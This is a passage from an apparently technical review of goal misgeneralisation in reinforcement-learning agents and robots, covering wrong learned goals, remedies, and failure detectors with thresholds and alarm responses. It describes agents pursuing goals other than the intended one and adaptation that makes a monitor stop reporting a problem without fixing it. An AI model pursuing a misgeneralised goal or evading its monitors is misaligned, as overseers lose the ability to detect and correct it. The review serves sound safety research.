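In each stage, the simulation adjusts w to raise the sum of the probability of reaching the target and a term that favours some randomness. With no other object in the maze, the adjustment stops when the target's value reaches a fixed level.

A simplified case shows what this implies. Suppose all features are equally easy to learn, all values start at zero, and the target's value must reach 1. Training on a red diamond splits this value equally between "red" and "diamond". If the next target is a red cross, "red" already supplies 0.5, so training only has to add the other 0.5, again in equal parts:

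| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Red cross only | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

After both stages, diamonds have a higher value than crosses, even though the second stage rewarded the agent only for reaching a cross. The old value persists, the shared feature grows stronger, and the new feature gains less than it would have alone. The real agents showed all three effects.

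To fit the full model, Brown and Young added 190 agents, most trained with distracting objects in the maze. The model has 57 parameters, shared by all 298 agents. It predicted which of two objects an agent would reach more often in 87.7% of clear cases. The figure fell to 79.0% without the attempts in which the agent reached neither object, probably because more close comparisons between rarely chosen objects then count as clear.

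These percentages come from the data used to fit the model, but its average prediction error was almost the same on agents left out of the fitting (0.153 instead of 0.151). Guessing all three outcomes with equal probability gave an error of 0.368. A version that considered only the last training stage had an error of 0.204, so earlier goals matter. Ignoring the order of the stages made little difference, with an error of 0.153.

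The study used one type of network in one kind of maze, with one training run per agent. Fitting the model also required measured choices from hundreds of agents, while a robot's designer usually has one agent and may not know which features to track.

### What adaptation preserves

Reward-free adaptation usually keeps the policy head frozen, so it also keeps whatever goal the agent learned. Suppose a CoinRun agent has learned to run to the end of the level instead of to the coin, and someone then repaints the levels and moves the coin. The agent can no longer recognise the obstacles and soon runs into one. Aligning its latent states with those from training could restore its skill at dodging obstacles, but it would then run past the coin to the end of the level.

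Here the repair does little harm, because the agent would probably have missed the coin anyway. But it could make matters worse if pursuing the wrong goal brings large penalties. When Shah and colleagues flipped the images of their sphere-visiting agent upside down, it got stuck. An agent that does nothing in that environment usually scores about zero, while one that follows the wrong partner collects large penalties. If the images were flipped and the agent also had the wrong partner, correcting the images would lead it to collect those penalties instead of scoring about zero.

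This is an argument, not an experimental result. Hansen et al. and Yoneda et al. tested adaptation to changes in how tasks looked, but they did not design their tests to distinguish the intended goal from a different goal that had earned the same rewards in training.

The old latent states may also lack information needed for the intended goal. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, trained a second policy to decide when an expert should take over from a CoinRun agent. When this policy received the raw image, it called the expert 11.4% of the time with a coin in view and never without one. When it received the agent's latent state instead, it called the expert less often with a coin in view (6.1%) than without (13.4%). Trinh and colleagues suspect that the latent state does not represent the coin at all. If so, a new policy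 head could not learn to find the coin from those latent states, and an encoder that reproduced them perfectly would not help with the intended task.

A frozen reward predictor can have the same error. If it learned that reaching the end wall gives a reward of 10, retraining the policy against it will only make the agent better at reaching the wall. This is plausible because the CoinRun critic also learned from correct rewards and still ignored the coin.

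#### Finding a second goal without rewards

Armstrong and colleagues ran the closest experiment to reward-free adaptation with a wrong goal. Their agent explored 50 levels where the coin had been moved, without receiving rewards, and saved images from the first 50 steps of each. An algorithm compared these images with rewarded and unrewarded ones from training and produced two possible reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and the other for getting the coin.

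An agent that maximised the average of the two reward functions collected the coin in 65.42% of levels. In another version, a person looked at one typical image for each reward function and picked the right function. After 100,000 more training steps with that function, the agent collected the coin in 71.70% of levels, compared with 59.13% for the original agent.

The unlabelled images helped by showing that two things which had always occurred together could occur separately, but it took the person's choice to identify which one the designers wanted. Averaging avoids this choice, but it works only if one course of action serves both goals reasonably well. The algorithm is also proprietary, so outsiders can't easily check whether it would find the right candidates in a less familiar problem.

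### When "the same task" has no single answer

In CoinRun, the designers know that they want the coin. In other cases, the reward function may leave open a question that nobody has considered. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. This is a mistake if the designers wanted lines, but not if they wanted yellow things, and the rewards in training were the same either way. Agents don't always favour colour, since shape usually mattered more in Brown and Young's mazes.

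Suppose the robot arm has learned to touch a red disc, and the disc on the new table has broken in two. Whether the arm should touch one half, both halves or neither depends on why the designers wanted it to touch the disc. If they were testing a sensor, either half will do. If it was practice for clearing the table, the arm should touch both. The reward function didn't include this purpose. If the designers had no particular purpose, they have to make a new decision about what the arm should do.

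Armstrong and colleagues use the term "model splintering" for changes after which once-valid definitions and concepts no longer apply. This can happen when a more detailed model of the world splits one category into several. The reward function can then be extended to the new situations in several natural ways, which may disagree. Only natural extensions count, because one can always invent a reward function that matches the old one in training and rewards absurd behaviour elsewhere. The task has a single answer in the new environment only if all the natural extensions favour the same behaviour.

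#### A corridor with an extra cell

The agent's model of the world can also change. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) considers an agent whose goal refers to states in its ontology, its model of what exists. If the agent replaces that ontology with a better one, the old goal may no longer be well defined. For example, an agent with a temperature goal defined by the movement of atoms might adopt a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects.

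In his worked example, an agent believes that it is in a corridor of four cells, and its goal is to stand in the rightmost one. It can tell only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. It then discovers that there are five cells. De Blanc looks for a translation φ that makes the two models agree as closely as possible about the effects of moving and about what the agent will observe. The new value of cell j is then

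U_new(j) = Σᵢ φ(i | j) U_old(i)

where φ(i | j) is the probability that new cell j corresponds to old cell i. The best translation found matches the two ends with each other and the new middle cell about equally with the two old middle cells. The rightmost cell therefore keeps its value of 1 and all others stay at 0, which is the intuitive answer.

The result is less convincing for other goals. If the goal had been to stand in the second cell from the left, the same translation would give a value of 1 to the new second cell and about 0.5 to the middle one. That 0.5 reflects how similarly the cells respond to movement and what the agent can observe there, not why anyone wanted the agent in the second cell. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is too slow for large models. Even in this small corridor, the search found several imperfect solutions, and he used the best of ten runs.

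### What can prevent or correct a wrong goal?

#### More varied training

The most direct remedy is to train the agent in some situations where the intended goal and the wrong one earn different rewards. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels.

A small share is not always enough. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated mouse to search mazes for cheese. When the cheese was usually in the top left corner, the mouse learned to look for the cheese itself only if about 10% of training levels had it elsewhere. Separating the two in 1% of levels was enough when the cheese was usually on a dish.

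This is because rare mistakes lower the average return only slightly. Suppose returns range from 0 to 1, and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of levels. A mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.01 in average return. Training never finds the exact optimum, and if it stops within 0.01 of the best possible average, it may produce this mouse.

Designers also have to know what to vary. In another of Shah and colleagues' experiments, an agent earned rewards for collecting apples while monsters chased it, and it could pick up shields for protection. Its training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always present. In a 200-step test, it often destroyed all the monsters and then went on collecting shields at the expense of apples. Training with 100-step episodes solved the problem. A designer could easily have overlooked episode length, because the colours, objects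 and rules were the same in training and in the test.

#### Training on the levels with the most regret

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose to look for the revealing levels automatically. For a policy π and a level θ, the regret is the gap between the best possible expected return and the return that the policy earns:

G(π; θ) = max over π′ of V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

Ordinary training maximises average return. In minimax-regret training, an adversary chooses the levels where the policy's regret is highest, and the policy learns to minimise that regret. The mouse that always runs to the corner may have a regret close to 1 when the cheese is elsewhere, so the adversary will keep choosing those levels even if they are otherwise rare.

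In theory, this solves the problem. If the policy can observe the whole level, some policy is optimal in every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum loses at most ε in any level, and therefore at most ε on average over any mixture of those levels.

In practice, the adversary has to find the levels and estimate the regret. The strongest version edited existing levels and calculated the best possible return exactly. It prevented goal misgeneralisation even when only one in 100,000 of the original training levels could reveal the wrong goal. But in a game where the mouse collects keys to open chests, the same level-editing method did worse than ordinary training when it had to estimate the best return from past attempts. High returns were hard to reach by chance in levels with few chests, so the method probably underestimated the policy's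 regret there.

The remedy also depends on a simulator that can produce levels that reveal which goal the agent learned, and on a reward that is correct in those levels. If the simulator can't generate levels where the cheese has moved, the adversary can't choose them. The method also needs rewards throughout, so it has to be applied before deployment.

#### Asking a person

A person can supply the missing information after deployment. Armstrong and colleagues' agent needed the person to make only one choice between two images. But it is hard for an agent to know when to ask. Trinh and colleagues let a CoinRun agent ask for help whenever its choice of action was unusually uncertain, with an expert agent trained on levels with moved coins standing in for the person. Help always improved the results, but the agent asked mostly at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin. Asking at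 random moments worked significantly better, probably because some of the help came earlier.

An agent could also keep several goals that fit the training data and ask a person whenever those goals favor different actions. Shah and colleagues point out that an agent that acts only when all the goals favor the same action may be too cautious to be useful. A person also can't report a preference they haven't formed yet, as with the broken disc, though they can decide on one.

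#### Instructions in language

The instruction "get the coin" distinguishes the coin from the right-hand end of the level, even if the coin is at that end in every training level. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) proposes a related remedy that uses feedback from a language model. A model trained on a wide range of text about coins and games may well predict correctly what the designers meant.

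But an agent can learn to disregard its instructions, like the robot policy that went for the alphabet soup when asked for the tomato sauce. Shah and colleagues found something similar in Gopher, an early large language model. They gave it ten examples of arithmetic problems, each with two unknown values that it had to ask for, and told it to answer once it knew all the values. When the problem was 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it first asked, "What's 6?" Current models would be unlikely to make this mistake, but the cause is not specific to Gopher. In all ten examples, the right first step was to ask a question, so a model that always asked one first would fit the examples as well as a model that followed the instruction.

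## Can an agent detect that the assumption has failed?

A CoinRun agent that runs past the coin receives images much like those from training, and its moves have their usual effects, so it may measure nothing unusual. With a new tablecloth, a robot arm receives unfamiliar images but may still reach the disc. Without rewards, an agent can directly measure only whether its input has changed and whether its model of the environment now makes wrong predictions. To judge whether it is doing the task badly, it has to assume some link between those measurements and success.

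### Distance, surprise and disagreement

One check is whether the agent's internal features are still close to those from training. Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, use the squared Mahalanobis distance:

D²(o) = (f(o) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(o) − μ)

Here f(o) is the list of features that a robot policy computes just before its output layer, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of those features in the training data. The covariance is used to scale each deviation by how much the feature varied in training. For a feature that is independent of the others, a deviation of 6 adds 9 to the score if the feature's standard deviation is 2, and 144 if it is 0.5.

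An agent with a world model can also check its predictions. Its surprise is the same loss that the space robots reduced when they adapted to damage:

KL( q(z | h, o) ‖ p(z | h) )

This compares the latent state that the agent infers from the new image o with its prediction from memory h.

Disagreement between models can also signal that the assumption has failed. Models trained on the same data tend to agree where the data settled the answer, and may differ elsewhere. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) uses disagreement to separate harmful changes in the data from harmless ones. A single robot policy that generates plans from random noise can also disagree with itself. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) sample many plans for one image and measure their entropy. They avoid variance because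 a robot may have two good options, such as grasping a cup from above or from the side, and variance would be high even when the policy is confident in both. Seligmann and colleagues need only one plan at a time, which they compare with the unexecuted part of the previous plan. SALT uses the same overlap for training.

### What surprise reveals

Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2023), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, built an alarm that needs no hand-set threshold. It goes off when

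KL( q(z | h, o) ‖ p(z | h) ) > KL( q(z | h, o) ‖ p(z | h₀) ) − KL( q(z | h, o) ‖ q(z | h₀, o) )

where h₀ is an empty memory. The left side is the surprise. The right side measures how much the image helps a model that has no memory to go on. In familiar conditions, memory predicts well and the image is informative, so the left side is small and the right side large. An unexpected event raises the left side, and an image that the model can't interpret lowers the right.

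The alarm went off falsely at most 1% of the time in unchanged games and control tasks. An older method based on an ensemble of models had average false-alarm rates of about 28% in the control tasks and 31% in Atari games, even with tuned settings. The experimenters measured detection by AUC, the probability that an altered case scores higher than a normal one (0.5 is chance). With a frozen encoder, flipping the agent's actions in a small grid world gave an AUC of 0.99, and the alarm went off almost at once. But changing the damping of a four-legged robot's joints gave an AUC of only 0.51, and the alarm took about 100 steps.

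Surprise can also come from gaps in the agent's experience. An agent trained to walk through a door from left to right had rarely seen the door from the right. When it started on that side, the unfamiliar view set off the alarm as if the environment had changed. Training the agent from both sides raised detection accuracy in this test from 49% to 91%.

#### Using surprise to ignore a bad sensor

In *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues use surprise to decide which observations to trust. Their simulated car has several sensors. Up to five fail at once, and at least one keeps working. The agent encodes different subsets of the sensor data and acts on the subset with the lowest surprise. Training with random sensor dropout prepares it for missing inputs. In 72 settings across three driving tasks, the agent could generally identify the failed sensors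 and keep earning high rewards. Under random pixel noise, it did about as well as an agent that had trained on such noise.

With only one sensor, the agent checks how well its world model can reconstruct each image without using memory. If the error is more than five standard deviations above the normal average, the agent tries to clean the image. If that fails, it ignores the image and continues from its own prediction. Experimenters tested this method on a four-lane driving task in 192 settings, and it scored highest under every type of noise. Corrupting more of the images did more harm than corrupting them more strongly. The same idea raised the quality score of videos generated by Cosmos, a large world model, from 0.755 to 0.810 when its input was corrupted. That score does not measure a robot's success.

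These tests corrupted the sensors but left the dynamics unchanged. If a wheel locks, the sensors are correct and the world model is wrong, so the agent should trust the sensors over the model. An agent that picks the least surprising sensors might instead ignore the ones that show the vehicle veering. The agent cannot tell from a high surprise value whether the sensors or the model is wrong.

### Setting the threshold

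Most alarms need a threshold, which designers usually set using normal runs. Suppose a robot completes 19 successful runs, and the threshold is the highest score in any of them. If the next successful run happens under the same conditions, each of the 20 runs is equally likely to have the highest score, so the chance of a false alarm is 1 in 20. This reasoning is the basis of conformal prediction. *FailureSpot* (2026) lets the threshold change during the run, because scores also rise and fall in normal runs.

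The guarantee covers only successful runs under familiar conditions. It does not limit how many failures the alarm misses, and it no longer holds when conditions change, which is when it is most needed. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) tested the detector from *SAFE* (2025) under changed conditions. The detector is a small network trained on labelled runs to predict failure from a policy's internal features. On one real-robot policy facing new objects, clutter and lighting, its F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct, was 0.41. Predicting failure every time would have scored 0.73. Adding altered scenes and reworded instructions to the training and calibration data raised the detector's score to 0.54. On a second policy, the same additions raised it from 0.75 to 0.81, slightly above the 0.77 for always predicting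 failure.

Römer and colleagues show what different alarm rules cost. Their detector combines the entropy of the robot's plans with a measure of how unfamiliar the image is. The table gives averages over five tasks, which include unfamiliar conditions:

| Alarm rule | Failures caught | Successful runs without an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Both signals high, strict threshold | 72% | 84% |
| Both signals high, looser threshold | 91% | 65% |
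| Either signal high, constant threshold | 93% | 43% |
| Either signal high, looser threshold | 100% | 5% |

They prefer the second rule, which also gives early warnings. However, their guarantee on false alarms does not apply to this rule's threshold, because they set the threshold separately for each moment and a long run has many chances to exceed it.

### Detectors on robots and language-model agents

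Seligmann and colleagues tested their two signals on six real tasks with about 80 runs each. The combined detector's area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect detector, ranged from 0.63 to 1.00 depending on the task and policy. The detector added at most 3 milliseconds to each planning step. Disagreement between plans worked well when the robot made jerky movements. Feature distance tended to work better when the robot repeated an action endlessly, as the arm did at the table edge.

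Failures can be harder to recognise in language-model agents, because an agent may stop early and still write a fluent reply. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied simulated customer-service agents for an airline and a shop. Their detector measures how far the model's internal activations lie from the average in successful runs. On 660 runs, of which 64 succeeded, it had an AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.72 for counting the steps. Its AUC fell to 0.62 when the experimenters excluded runs with a tool error. They also asked a language model with 24 billion parameters to judge the transcripts. It classified 99% of runs as failures, and its confidence scores separated failures from successes no better than chance, though a current model might do better.

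Even a useful detector produces mostly false alarms if failures are rare. If a detector catches about 63% of failures and flags 10% of successful runs, 25% of its alarms are correct when 5% of runs fail, and 6% when 1% fail. In 1,000 runs with 10 failures, it would raise about 6 correct alarms and 99 false ones. At this failure rate, if a needless stop costs one euro, stopping at every alarm saves money only if each failure caught saves more than about 16 euros.

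Adaptation can also stop a detector from reporting a problem without solving it. Once an encoder has learned to match the old distribution of latent states, a check that measures distance from that distribution will find little difference, even if the encoder pairs images with the wrong states. Training a world model on its own prediction error likewise reduces surprise without necessarily solving the problem. An adapting agent therefore needs at least one signal that its training does not optimise. It may also need a new threshold, since Naagarajan and Streif warn that their reference data do not remain valid after a change of agent.

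### Estimating the success rate without labels

An operator may want to know how often an agent succeeds in its new environment, not only whether a particular run looks suspicious. Unlabelled data alone cannot answer this, because they contain no information about which answers are right. Steinhardt and Liang (2016), in *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure*, proved that it can be enough to assume that the input consists of three views that are independent of one another once the correct answer is fixed, even if the new data do not resemble the training data.

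In a simple case, a front camera, a side camera and a force sensor each judge whether the gripper has touched the disc. Suppose each is as accurate for touches as for misses, and their errors are unrelated. For each sensor, let a = 2 × accuracy − 1, and for each pair, let c = 2 × rate of agreement − 1. Then c₁₂ = a₁a₂, and likewise for the other pairs, so

a₁ = √(c₁₂ c₁₃ / c₂₃)

If the two cameras agree in 74% of trials, the front camera and the force sensor in 66%, and the side camera and the force sensor in 62%, the values of c are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. This gives a₁ = 0.8, so the front camera is right 90% of the time, which we can calculate without checking any of the trials.

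But a₁ = −0.8 fits equally well, because three sensors that are right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time agree with each other exactly as often as three that are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. Steinhardt and Liang point out that if someone swapped the meanings of the digits 0 and 1, no one could tell from unlabelled images. Their method therefore computes the error under the most favourable relabelling, which leaves the same gap as in the ring of six cells.

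Shared errors are a more practical danger. If glare causes both cameras to make the same mistakes, they might agree in 80% of trials instead of 74%. The formula would then put the front camera's accuracy at 95%, even though that accuracy had not improved. Steinhardt and Liang avoided this problem in their experiment by building each test image from the pixels of three separate images of the same digit. With 10,000 unlabelled images, their estimates of the error stayed accurate as they dimmed the images further.

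The method also extends to sequences, where the past, the present and the future can serve as the three views. These are independent given the current hidden state if the agent moves at random. If the agent chooses its actions based on the current image, misreading that image affects what happens next, and the views are no longer independent. Even when the views are independent, the method only estimates how well the agent recognises states, and the agent may still have the wrong goal.

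#### Judging robots by simulated video

Recent work on robots uses world models instead. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), a world model generated a predicted video of each session from its first image and recorded actions, and GPT-5 judged whether the task succeeded. With 90 sessions for each of six policies, the estimated success rates had a correlation of 0.983 with the real ones. *WorldEval* (2025) ranked policies almost as reliably in an office, a living room and a kitchen as in the laboratory that supplied their training data.

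These estimates depend on the world model's dynamics still being correct. A model trained only on intact rovers would probably produce a video of the damaged rover driving straight ahead. The estimates also depend on the judge. *RoboFQE* (2026) notes that any mistakes an automatic success detector makes carry over into the estimated performance.

A few true labels can correct such a bias. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines many automatic judgments with a small set of checked ones. For instance, if a model judges 90% of 1,000 runs successful, and a person checks 50 of them at random and finds that the model's success rate for those 50 is 12 points too high, the corrected estimate is 78%. Fifty checks leave considerable uncertainty, but they provide information that more unlabelled data would not.

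### Which failures leave a trace?

The table applies these signals to the ways the same-task assumption can fail. Most entries are inferred from how the signals work, and not all of these have been tested directly.

| What has gone wrong | Signal that may appear | Why it may not help |
|---|---|---|
| The dynamics have changed | Prediction error rises where the agent acts | The change may affect only actions that the agent never tries |
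| Actions have new meanings | Prediction error rises while the encoder is frozen | An adapting encoder can mirror its latent states |
| The encoder has made a symmetric misreading | None | Every prediction still comes true |
| Observations lack needed information | Plans scatter or contradict one another | The policy may confidently choose a default action |
| The agent visits states in other proportions | Latent states look unusual as a group | The agent may be working perfectly |
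| The operator wants something else | None | The reward affects neither the images nor the dynamics |
| The agent learned another goal | Often none | It can act consistently in familiar scenes |
| The task no longer makes sense | The scene may look unfamiliar | An empty table may look normal |

Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge that their detector can miss a robot that ignores its instruction, because the robot's features and plans may both look normal. This gives some support to the entry on wrong goals. They suggest adding a vision-language model to judge what the robot has achieved, but this would bring back a learned reward and its errors.

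The agent itself can also change. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes the case where someone rounds the network's outputs to save computing power. This fault is easy to find without rewards by comparing the outputs of the original and rounded networks on the same stored observations.

### Responding to an alarm

Stopping is safe only if the agent can reach a safe state. A robot arm at a table can usually stop where it is, but a car in traffic cannot do so safely, and a walking robot may fall if it stops mid-stride. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* mentions pulling over as a cautious response to sensor failure. To pull over, the car must steer partly by its own predictions, which become less accurate the longer it goes without a usable image.

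Asking a person for help works if the alarm comes early enough and the person has information that the agent lacks. Römer and colleagues' preferred rule gave its correct warnings after 30% of the maximum episode length on average. That leaves time to intervene in a slow task, but a person who sees only the same blurred image as the agent may not know what to do. People's attention is also limited. Naagarajan and Streif recommend using their scores to decide which runs a person reviews first. They also want a permanent record of the alarms, because an operator could otherwise use the detector to quietly discard failed runs.

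Returning to the unadapted policy requires a saved copy of its weights and some reason to think it is safer in the new conditions. Returning would have helped the standing walker that *MoVie* made worse, but not the arm at the table edge, whose unadapted policy was the problem. The old policy must also be able to take over from wherever the adapted one has left the robot.

Undoing a single update also requires a saved copy of the old weights, and a test that can detect a bad update. Ji and colleagues make this easier by preventing each new update from affecting the controls until later images support it. Restoring the old weights does not reverse the effects of actions that an update has already influenced. If a language-model agent has deleted the wrong file, for example, the operator also needs a backup of that file.
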